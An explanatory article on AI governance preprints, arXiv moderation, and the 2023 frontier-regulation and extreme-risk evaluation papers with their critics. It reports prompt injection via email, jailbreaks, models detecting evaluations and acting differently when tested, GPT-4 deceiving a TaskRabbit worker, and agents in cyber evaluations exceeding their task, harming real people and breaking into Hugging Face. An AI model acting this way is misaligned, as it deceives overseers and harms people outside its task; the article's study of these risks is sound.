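# AI governance proposals published as preprints: how they are written, why they persuade, and how governments use them

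## What a technical-policy preprint is

A technical-policy preprint is a paper that argues for laws, rules or institutions, is written like a technical research paper, and is published without peer review. Researchers who want to influence how governments regulate artificial intelligence have used the format heavily since 2018.

One of the two best-known examples is "Frontier AI Regulation", which twenty-four authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks posted in July 2023 on arXiv, the largest open server for papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. The paper is about foundation models, AI models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It proposes safety standards, reporting duties and government enforcement for "frontier" models, the most capable foundation models, which might seriously threaten public safety. It looks like a machine-learning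 paper, with an abstract, numbered sections, a chart with a logarithmic axis and 286 numbered references, but no journal refereed it. A footnote in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later paper on regulating frontier models, has "arXiv" where a journal's name would normally go.

Papers like this raise some questions that have little to do with whether their proposals are good. Does their authority come from the arguments, the names on the first page, or the technical appearance? Who in government uses them? Would peer review have changed the text or what officials did with it?

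### Preprints and arXiv

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. Most definitions assume that review comes later. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Pre-prints vs Pre-proof/Pre-press* defines a preprint as a version that precedes formal review and journal publication. Puebla, an officer of the Committee on Publication Ethics, notes that authors later submit most preprints to journals. The July 2023 paper doesn't fit this pattern well, since no journal version followed and other researchers cite the arXiv version.

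Researchers shared preprints before the web existed. In the 1980s, physics institutes mailed each week's manuscripts to friends at other institutes, as Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). By 1991, Joanne Cohn, a postdoc, was emailing new string theory papers to a list that had grown too long to manage by hand. Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos, wrote scripts to automate the list, and these grew into arXiv. Cornell University later hosted arXiv, which became an independent nonprofit in July 2026.

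Sigurðsson describes the early arXiv as a system that ran on reputation. Authors and readers were both professional researchers, and anyone who posted bad work could expect colleagues to notice. That check depends on readers spotting mistakes. String theorists usually can when they read string theory, but an official reading a regulation paper with an appendix on how neural networks improve with scale may not be able to, so the check probably protects officials less well.

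### From submission to posting on arXiv

arXiv moderates papers, which is a much lighter check than refereeing. Volunteers who know a field look at whether a submission is on topic and whether professional researchers would plausibly find it interesting. They do not judge whether it is right.

An author posting in a subject area for the first time needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. Until January 2026, an email address at a reputable institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The endorser should know the author or see the paper, but need not read it closely or verify the results.

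The author then uploads the files, enters the title and abstract, and picks a category, which for AI governance is usually cs.CY, "Computers and Society". arXiv describes the next stages on its help page *Submission Status*. A draft is "incomplete" until the author submits it, and arXiv deletes incomplete drafts after 14 days without an update. Once the author submits, the status changes to "processing" while arXiv analyses the files, and then to "submitted", which means the paper is in the queue for the next announcement.

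Moderators look at the paper around this point. arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page describes a typical day's work as ten papers in about ten minutes, or one minute each. The July 2023 paper runs to nearly forty pages before the references, and moderators aren't expected to read it all. They mostly glance at the title and abstract and often know the people involved, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier. An established author with a clean record usually gets through unless something raises a concern. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the system posts it, so its presence on arXiv may mean only that nobody objected.

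A smaller share of papers goes "on hold", sometimes for minor problems. In *Why is my submission on Hold?* arXiv tells authors to check for broken references, leftover line numbers and PDFs without machine-readable text. A paper may also be in the wrong category, outside arXiv's scope, or unusual enough to need a second look. A hold may take several days to clear. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that holds had recently risen faster than rejections as AI-generated submissions surged. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) counted 40,363 submissions for September 2026, about double the number two years earlier.

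arXiv can also move a paper to another category or decline it. Its *Policies for specific content types* rule out most opinion pieces, material about political causes and proposals for future research, which puts a paper recommending new legislation fairly close to the line. Authors can appeal, although arXiv warns in *Appealing a moderation decision* that it may want a journal to accept the paper first.

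Papers that clear these checks appear in batches at 20:00 Eastern time, from Sunday to Thursday. *Availability of submissions* gives a cut-off of 14:00, so a paper submitted just before then on a Tuesday can be online six hours later. arXiv assigns the identifier used to cite the paper only when it appears, and the paper then becomes part of the permanent record. Authors can post revised versions, but arXiv considers a request for complete removal only if the submitter had no right to license the work.

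### What a refereed journal does with the same paper

At a journal, an editor reads the submission first and may reject it within days as unsuitable. Otherwise, the editor asks outside experts, usually two or three, to read the whole paper and report on whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether the authors have missed or misdescribed earlier work, and whether the paper adds enough to be worth publishing. In most fields, the authors never learn who these referees were.

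The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it, or asks for changes. The authors revise, answer the reports point by point, and often go through a second round of review. This commonly takes months and can take more than a year. After acceptance, the publisher edits and typesets the article, and some journals release an uncorrected proof in the meantime. The large machine-learning conferences compress the process into a fixed schedule. Referees score each paper, the authors have a short time to reply, and senior reviewers decide.

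UKRIO warns that peer review may lead to rejection or to significant changes in a paper's analysis and interpretation, and that the conclusions of preprints may be unreliable. Sigurðsson, by contrast, says multiple studies have found that most papers change little in review, though he often points out that adding the word "no" is also a small change. Neither was thinking of proposals for regulation. Sigurðsson is an astrophysicist, and UKRIO was writing with the biomedical preprints of the COVID-19 pandemic in mind.

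A policy paper also contains different kinds of claims, some much easier for referees to test than others. In the July 2023 paper, for instance, the authors maintain that certain abilities can appear suddenly as AI models grow. Other researchers dispute this and attribute the jumps to how people measure performance. The authors reply in an appendix, and a referee with the right background could have assessed that exchange. The suggestion that governments consider licensing developers is harder to referee because it rests on judgements about risk, cost and what regulators can manage. Two competent referees might well disagree about it without either having made an error.

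Still, a paper that argues for a course of action can be refereed. Computer scientists use the term "position paper" for a paper whose main contribution is an argued view rather than a new result. The July 2023 paper is one in substance. Two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, now referee position papers on separate tracks. In its 2026 call, ICML asks reviewers to judge mainly whether the position is compelling, while its main track emphasises original research and novel results. NeurIPS keeps its usual tests of novelty, rigour and significance but accepts a wider range of methods and sets different criteria for significance. Since October 2025, under the change announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section has considered a position paper only after a journal or conference has refereed and accepted it.

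### The usual parts

The July 2023 paper is a convenient specimen, because it has nearly every feature that readers associate with the genre.

The paper opens with a one-paragraph abstract that gives the problem, the proposed "building blocks" of regulation and the first safety standards. A busy reader could get the outline of the proposal from the abstract alone. A longer executive summary in plain language follows. Machine-learning papers rarely have one. Think tanks and consultancies write them for officials who will not read the rest, so including one is a fairly good sign that the paper was written for officials too.

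In the body, authors give their main ideas capitalised names, such as the "Proliferation Problem", and use those names in later sections. Other people can easily borrow the names too.

The paper has five figures and three tables. One chart plots the computing power that developers used to train notable AI systems over several decades, from data that anyone can check. Another figure is a diagram of the paper's three-part argument, and one of the tables sorts imaginary AI systems into levels of risk. Of these three, only the chart reports measurements, although they all look similar to a reader leafing through.

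The references have the same levelling effect, since a bracketed number looks identical whether it leads to an article in *Nature*, a draft of the European Union's AI law or an economist's blog posts about giving his midterm exam to a chatbot. The list includes all of these. Of the first fifty entries, 21 point to arXiv versions, although conferences had also refereed several of those papers. Numbered references are customary in the genre but not required. *From Principles to Rules*, also on arXiv, has the full footnotes of a legal article, including the date each web page was consulted.

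In a section on uncertainties and limitations near the end, the authors concede that their scheme could concentrate power in a few companies, or that industry could shape the rules in its own favour. They also note that some of them would have preferred to define frontier AI by whether a developer is trying to exceed existing capabilities, without first judging how dangerous the model might be. Scientific papers often include such admissions, which are rare in lobbying documents.

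Two technical appendices follow. The first discusses possible legal definitions of a frontier model, including one based on how much computation was used in training. The second summarises research on scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Much of the quantitative material is in these appendices, and a reader can follow the policy argument without reading them.

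The last standard part is a note on authorship, which is easy to miss. It explains that a name on the paper does not imply agreement with every claim in it, or endorsement by that person's employer. A paper with 24 contributors from many organisations probably needs such a note to get everyone to sign. Readers therefore cannot assume that all 24 support each recommendation, or that any company has promised to accept the rules its staff helped to write.

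### Neighbouring kinds of document

Several other kinds of document make similar arguments to similar readers, and "white paper" is the loosest label among them. The term began with British government documents that set out policy. Companies and campaign groups now use it for almost any report that explains a problem and recommends a solution, so readers can't tell from the label who checked the contents.

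A law review article relies mainly on statutes and court decisions, and it appears only after the journal's editors (students, at most American law schools) have selected it and checked its footnotes. A think tank issues a report under its own name and reputation, usually after internal or external review, whereas a preprint's authors decide for themselves when it is ready. A company statement gives the company's position, but when company employees co-write a preprint, the usual disclaimer is that it represents only the authors' views, and some of them may not agree with every point.

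## What the two 2023 papers proposed

The other well-known paper, from May 2023, describes the tests that the July proposal would need, and seven people co-wrote both. Together, the papers argue that future AI models may be able to do severe harm, that developers can test for this, and that governments should make sure developers run the tests and act on the results. Some steps in this argument rest on events that had already happened by 2023, while others are forecasts, or judgements about how much caution is worth its drawbacks.

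### What counts as a frontier model

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call a highly capable foundation model "frontier" if it could have dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing personalised disinformation with little instruction, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The word "could" is important because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The authors thought no model then in use had such capabilities, but regulators should assume the next generation might.

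The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. In one experiment the authors cite, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. Someone who builds a system to find toxic molecules knows what it is for, so the authors would leave such systems to more targeted laws.

They also admit that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. They consider legal definitions in an appendix, including a simple compute threshold, but find none fully satisfying and make no definite recommendation. An expert agency could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but it might keep lengthening the list, and developers would still not know in advance whether a planned model fell under the rules. Regulators could instead cover any model likely to outperform the best one already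 shown to be safe, but models differ in so many ways that this is hard to predict.

### Why rules for particular uses may not be enough

Many AI regulations apply to specific uses of a system, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why this approach would miss some of the danger from frontier models.

They call one the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Part of their evidence is the disputed jumps in ability as models grow, such as in unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi. The better evidence probably comes from models already on the market. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step could improve its answers considerably, and that a model with a calculator and a search engine did much better than the same model alone. A developer who had tested only the original product would have missed both improvements.

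The "Deployment Safety Problem" is that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model. They train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary text, such as an email with a command that makes an AI email assistant send its owner's data to a stranger. Both techniques were well documented by 2023.

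The "Proliferation Problem" is that capabilities spread. The authors list five cases:

- Nvidia released StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts were using its pictures later that year.
- Researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in about two years.
- DeepMind had a language model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.
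- Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and copies were on public websites within a week.
- A Stanford team spent less than $600 imitating ChatGPT, although later research suggested that the method doesn't match the larger model's abilities.

The authors warn that these cases may not be typical and that some were harmless. Still, the new capabilities took between a week and two years to spread.

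The authors conclude from these problems that regulation should begin while a company is still developing a model. They argue that criminals and hostile governments will ignore rules about use, so regulators should act before these groups get hold of the model. There was good evidence for the three problems, but the authors were forecasting that a *dangerous* capability would arise and spread in the same way. Asking developers to bear costs before any harm occurs is also a value judgement, so a reader could accept all three problems and still prefer to wait.

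### Standards, visibility and compliance

One of the proposed regime's three "building blocks" is a process for writing safety standards, in which AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives would take part. Companies would try out practices voluntarily, and successful practices could later become law. The authors concede that good tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist.

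Another proposal is to give regulators visibility into frontier models through company disclosures, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. Because this information would be valuable to thieves and rival states, regulators should collect only what they need and restrict who sees it.

The last is compliance, for which the authors describe increasingly strict measures. The mildest is for companies to certify themselves. Under stricter measures, a supervisory authority can inspect companies, publicly name offenders, fine them and keep them out of the market. The strictest is a licence, which a company must obtain before it acts.

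A licence to deploy would resemble the approval a drug needs before it goes on sale. The authors also consider a licence to develop, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. They point to two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

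The authors considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also wanted governments to hire experts first and to help smaller developers with the cost of compliance.

"Frontier AI Regulation" predicts that self-regulation will probably fall short. It supports this mainly by comparison with aviation, power generation, medicines and banking, where governments already require permission. Those comparisons show that licensing is a normal tool for dangerous industries, but whether frontier AI is one of them depends on the paper's earlier forecast about dangerous capabilities.

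### The proposed safety standards

Under the initial standards the paper proposes, developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They would also let outside experts examine the model, base decisions about its release on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment as new information came in. The paper's scheme for release decisions has four levels, each illustrated by a hypothetical AI system.

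| Assessed risk | What the developer would do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No severe risk | Release it with no extra restrictions under these rules | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Keep the model away from high-risk parties and monitor it closely, perhaps for a year | An assistant that can summarise large amounts of research but has no new insights |
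| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Check users' identities, ban some applications and limit customisation | An assistant that can help create vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would evade them |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reduce enough | Withhold it, guard it from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

In this scheme, a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

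Developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and remain able to withdraw a model quickly. For frontier models, the authors suggest avoiding large jumps in capability between generations and using small-scale experiments to predict what a bigger model will be able to do. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment. The survey is evidence that experts supported the practice, but nobody had yet shown how much it would reduce the risk.

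The authors list many uncertainties, including how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and whether strict rules will push companies abroad. The regime also depends on the most capable models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could afford to build one, the authors say, it might make more sense to regulate use and strengthen society's defences. They also worry that governments could abuse the power to restrict AI. Even so, they conclude that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action. This is a value judgement, and much of the later argument is about whether it is right.

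### Testing models for extreme risks

To use the four-level scheme, a developer needs a way to tell which level a model belongs to. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had addressed that problem two months earlier in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They use "extreme" to mean harm such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. They cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows how worried researchers were but gives little evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is.

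"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model is able to do something that could cause extreme harm, and an alignment evaluation measures whether it has a propensity to do so. For example, a model might be capable of planning a cyberattack yet refuse every request for help with one.

The paper names nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete.

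| Capability | What a model could do |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems while avoiding detection |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what it must hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to act unethically |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Obtain weapons, or help people build them |
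| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, or speed up people who do |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is an AI model, and whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape from its environment, earn money and run copies of itself elsewhere |

The authors suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, on the assumption that somebody will misuse it or that it will cause harm by itself. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, reflecting a judgement that releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than restricting a safe one.

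ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word. The authors expected alignment to be harder to test than capability. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. They recommended testing a model's behaviour in many settings, including some designed to tempt it, and studying its internal workings.

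The results would feed into four kinds of decision:

- **Training.** Developers would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs, then test the new model at intervals during training. If the results were worrying, they could pause, change their methods or train a weaker model.
- **Deployment.** The results would help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Release would be gradual, and testing would continue afterwards. Even a coding assistant for a company's own staff might need checks first.
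- **Transparency.** Developers would report worrying results to regulators and to each other, and could demonstrate dangerous abilities to policymakers.
- **Security.** Riskier models would get stronger protection, such as isolation from other systems, close monitoring and a way to shut them off quickly.

The developer's own staff would do some of the testing, because they know the model best and have the fullest access. Independent researchers and auditors would do the rest. The paper doesn't specify what score should stop a release. It describes evaluation as necessary but not sufficient, and the market for outside audits as underdeveloped.

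The papers acknowledge several ways testing could fail, though in 2023 the worst versions of these failures were still predictions. Testers may not think of the right danger, or may fail to bring out an ability that users later discover. A company might train its model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. A model that can detect an evaluation could behave well only while it is being tested. The tests might also do harm. During ARC's evaluation, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

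### Licensing and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published the best-known attack on the July proposal within days. It began as a review of an early copy that the paper's authors gave him. One of them, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen the criticism.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, starts from the fact that foundation models are general-purpose tools. He thinks no one can guarantee that a foundation model will never be used for harm, just as no one can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer who must guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a restricted service, while a few companies keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those companies gain enormous power over everyone else. Others will then try to train or steal their own models, and the board that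 issues licences could become the most powerful body in the world. If AI does not become so powerful, the rules were unnecessary. Howard therefore concludes that the proposal does the most damage in the situation it was designed to address.

He would regulate how people use AI and hold them liable for harm. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would protect places such as chemical laboratories directly. He also favours open models, which anyone can download and study, because they let many more people work on defences.

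Howard says that the paper fails to address the gap between people who have the full model and people who have only a restricted service. This is only partly fair, because Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the danger of concentrated power and suggest strong competition enforcement and wide access to low-risk systems as remedies. But they give the problem only a short paragraph, which is little for what may be the main objection to licensing.

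The July paper's objection to regulating use is that a thief or a foreign government will not obey the rules. Howard replies that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. That is true while the model is unused, but it does little to answer the objection if the first person to use the model is a thief.

Much of the disagreement is about whether powerful AI will be more like a computer, which does more good the more people have it, or more like a dangerous pathogen. Howard is confident that open access will help defenders more than attackers. Anderljung and colleagues leave the question open, and in 2023 neither side had the data to settle it.

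Two other critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had made a more practical case a month before the July paper appeared. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue that governments could not enforce licences because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They put the cost of training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, at under $1 million. The hourly prices they quote imply roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their figure is towards the low end, though bulk buyers pay less. They say a compute threshold would work for a few years at most before too many people could afford to cross it.

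They also expect licensing to concentrate the industry, which could create new risks. If thousands of applications rely on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, one bad result could keep a person from being hired anywhere.

Licensing is unlikely to be both unenforceable and a serious barrier to competition, unless law-abiding newcomers stay out while criminals ignore the rules, which would be a bad outcome. The cost argument is stronger against a fixed threshold than against one that rises with the state of the art, because existing capabilities get cheaper while the newest models may stay expensive. A delay of a few years could still be worthwhile if governments used it to prepare, but whether it justifies less competition is a value judgement.

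### Whether a regulator could make it work

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists, instead examines whether licensing and three other kinds of AI regulation are technically possible and whether government agencies could run them.

Guha and colleagues first ask whether regulators have the right target. A widely reported June 2023 preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that chatbots could give students without scientific training pointers towards causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues got substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. If laboratories and suppliers of materials are the real bottleneck, they argue, it may be better to regulate those. The July paper already counts a capability as dangerous only if it adds to what people could do without the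 model, and it also proposes that DNA synthesis companies screen orders. The disagreement is partly over whether anyone had measured the added risk before proposing rules, and in 2023 the measurements were poor.

Their objections to licensing itself are harder to answer. A car safety regulator can design a crash test because it knows how people use cars, but foundation models have no single use, so it is unclear what a licence test should measure. Developers often update their models, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The number of models that need a licence could grow quickly, and developers abroad might evade the scheme.

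The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so licensing AI products is possible. But those devices have fairly narrow purposes, and the agency's approach may not suit frontier models. Its drug reviews are also slow, and a standard application still took a median of about ten months in 2018. Carpenter (2024) also thinks simple FDA-style approval is a poor fit for frontier AI, because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms.

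A policy brief based on the same research, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), recommends that developers report harmful incidents and that outside auditors check their claims under government oversight. This would let officials learn about the risks without a huge increase in staff. Anderljung and colleagues also want reporting and audits, so the two groups differ mainly over the licence.

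According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the US First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but it does not rule out regulation. The government would still have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

*From Principles to Rules*, by Anderljung and four colleagues, partly answers the feasibility problem. It suggests starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. Regulators would closely oversee how companies applied the principles and urgently build their own expertise. The approach assumes that officials are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. Regulators would not need a perfect test on the first day, but they would need skilled people to enforce vague duties, and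 Guha and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough.

### The word "frontier"

Some critics object to the name as well as the proposal. In *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), Helfrich called for people to reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Jacobin, 2024), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that talk of a frontier helped to excuse conquest and exploitation in American history, and that technology companies have used it to suggest that they answer to no law.

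Jack Stilgoe, who researches responsible innovation, made a more political complaint in a comment reproduced in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). He said that OpenAI had coined the term and that the British government was letting industry set its agenda. Sanders and Schneier trace the term to 2018, but that doesn't settle who used it first.

One defence of the word is that it names a useful category. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* calls it very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should cover more than those. Linking the July paper with lawlessness is also a little odd, since the paper uses the word to argue for more law. But the complaint about agendas has some force, because terms can influence what governments choose to regulate, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out.

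The strongest practical objection may be that the definition of "frontier model" changes from paper to paper. Shevlane and colleagues define it as a model that is both highly capable and different from existing models in scale, design or abilities. In the July paper, it must also be potentially dangerous. *From Principles to Rules* drops the danger requirement and includes any general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Someone who reads all three could easily think that every leading model is dangerous by definition.

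### How the premises stand in December 2026

The claim that capabilities spread quickly has held up well. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The comparison also supports critics of licensing, because its two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from China, and an American or British licence would not have stopped their developers.

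The July paper described reliable control of AI systems as a largely unsolved problem. Developers still can't guarantee that these systems will behave as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI therefore puts more emphasis on oversight, which often means having one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning.

The most doubtful premise is that tests can show how a model will behave after release. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues had listed this kind of awareness as a dangerous capability in 2023, because a model could use it to behave differently when tested.

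The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test, since a model can suspect a test and behave as it would anyway. But when a model behaves well and suspects a test almost every time, evaluators have very few other runs to compare, so they can't easily tell whether it would behave as well without the suspicion. AISI also finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which is making their written reasoning less useful to evaluators. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

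Capability tests have been less affected than alignment tests. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might not have tried. Shevlane and colleagues proposed assuming the worst about any model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that rule is therefore still usable. Good results on an alignment test are a much weaker reason to relax the safeguards.

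The tests have also done harm, as the May paper warned they might. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had a similar incident that July, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

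These incidents weaken Howard's case for regulating only use. He was right that a model does nothing until someone runs it, but developers have to run their models to test them, and testing alone can hurt people outside the company.

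## Large-author AI governance reports since 2018 and how they are written

The two 2023 papers followed a method that was then about six years old. A few researchers hold a workshop, write a draft, ask others to comment or join, and publish under a long list of names. Miles Brundage, who ran the earliest of these projects with Shahar Avin, was still publishing this way in 2026. The number of authors has varied over time, but authors now explain more carefully what being listed does not commit them to.

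### The 2018 and 2020 reports

In February 2017, Brundage and Avin chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on how "bad actors" might misuse AI. Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two research centres concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They invited specialists in AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

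After opening talks, the participants split into groups to discuss threats and then defences. A smaller group returned on the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the workshop notes and their own research, then sent it to all the participants and some other experts.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and allow new ones, from automated phishing emails to swarms of small drones. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers think about how others could misuse their work, that the field borrow methods from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. These four recommendations are so broad that few readers could object to them,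 and it would be hard to check later whether anyone had followed them.

The report's main contribution to this kind of report was the way it was written. Sixteen of its 26 authors are on the published list of 36 workshop participants, and the other ten joined later. The remaining 20 participants did not become authors.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed a more practical problem: many AI developers had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to check whether developers followed them. Its ten recommendations include a task force on outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and government money to give academics more computing power. They are more specific than the 2018 recommendations, but many are only for a pilot, a task force or more research.

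The authors also added an appendix on how they had written the report. The project began with a workshop on trust in AI, held in San Francisco in April 2019. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and the authors say the workshop also had too few people of colour, people with disabilities and people from low-income communities. The organisers then looked for new authors whose expertise would complement the original group's. Only 14 of the 59 authors are on the list of 35 workshop attendees, so most of the authors joined after the project had started.

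The authors narrowed the subject from trust in AI development to verifiable claims, partly in response to comments from reviewers outside the group.

### The papers of 2023 and 2024

Four of these papers, released between May and November 2023, addressed governments more directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind led the May paper on testing models. Markus Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, was first author of the July paper on regulation.

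Also in July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compared four bodies that governments might set up. One would report on the state of the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Another would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a little like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A third, a public-private partnership, could spread access to advanced AI, and the fourth, a joint research project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, could work on safety. The authors didn't choose between the four, and pointed out problems with each. The joint project, for example, might take safety researchers away from the leading AI companies, where they may be more useful.

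In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) considered only whether developers should let anyone download their most capable models. They argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too risky to release this way, at least at first, because users could remove the safeguards and the developer could never recall the model. For each benefit of open release, such as outside scrutiny, they suggested a less risky way of getting some of it. Twelve of the 22 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, so this paper is closer to a think tank report with guest authors than the regulation paper is.

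The next large paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), argued that AI chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because they are physical objects that officials can count and a few companies dominate important steps in making them. It described 12 ways to use this fact, including an international chip registry, mandatory reports from cloud providers, and physical limits on how chips connect to each other. The authors said they "vary significantly" in their views of which, if any, would be desirable. This was a useful addition, because readers of the earlier papers often have to guess where the authors disagreed.

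### Reports convened by governments, and a return to auditing

Governments then began to convene large groups of their own. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, world leaders mandated what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, chairs the report. The first edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. A team of more than 30 people wrote the text.

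The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier to recruit people who disagree about policy. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although both had argued in 2023 against licensing AI developers.

In April 2025, Singapore similarly brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft, which an eight-person committee based on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, and went through several rounds of comments. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gave more space to preparing society for AI failures. It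 came with a companion report containing ten principles for managing AI agents, which act with little human supervision. The contributors came from Huawei and Alibaba as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas none of the coalition papers from 2018 to 2024 lists a Chinese institution.

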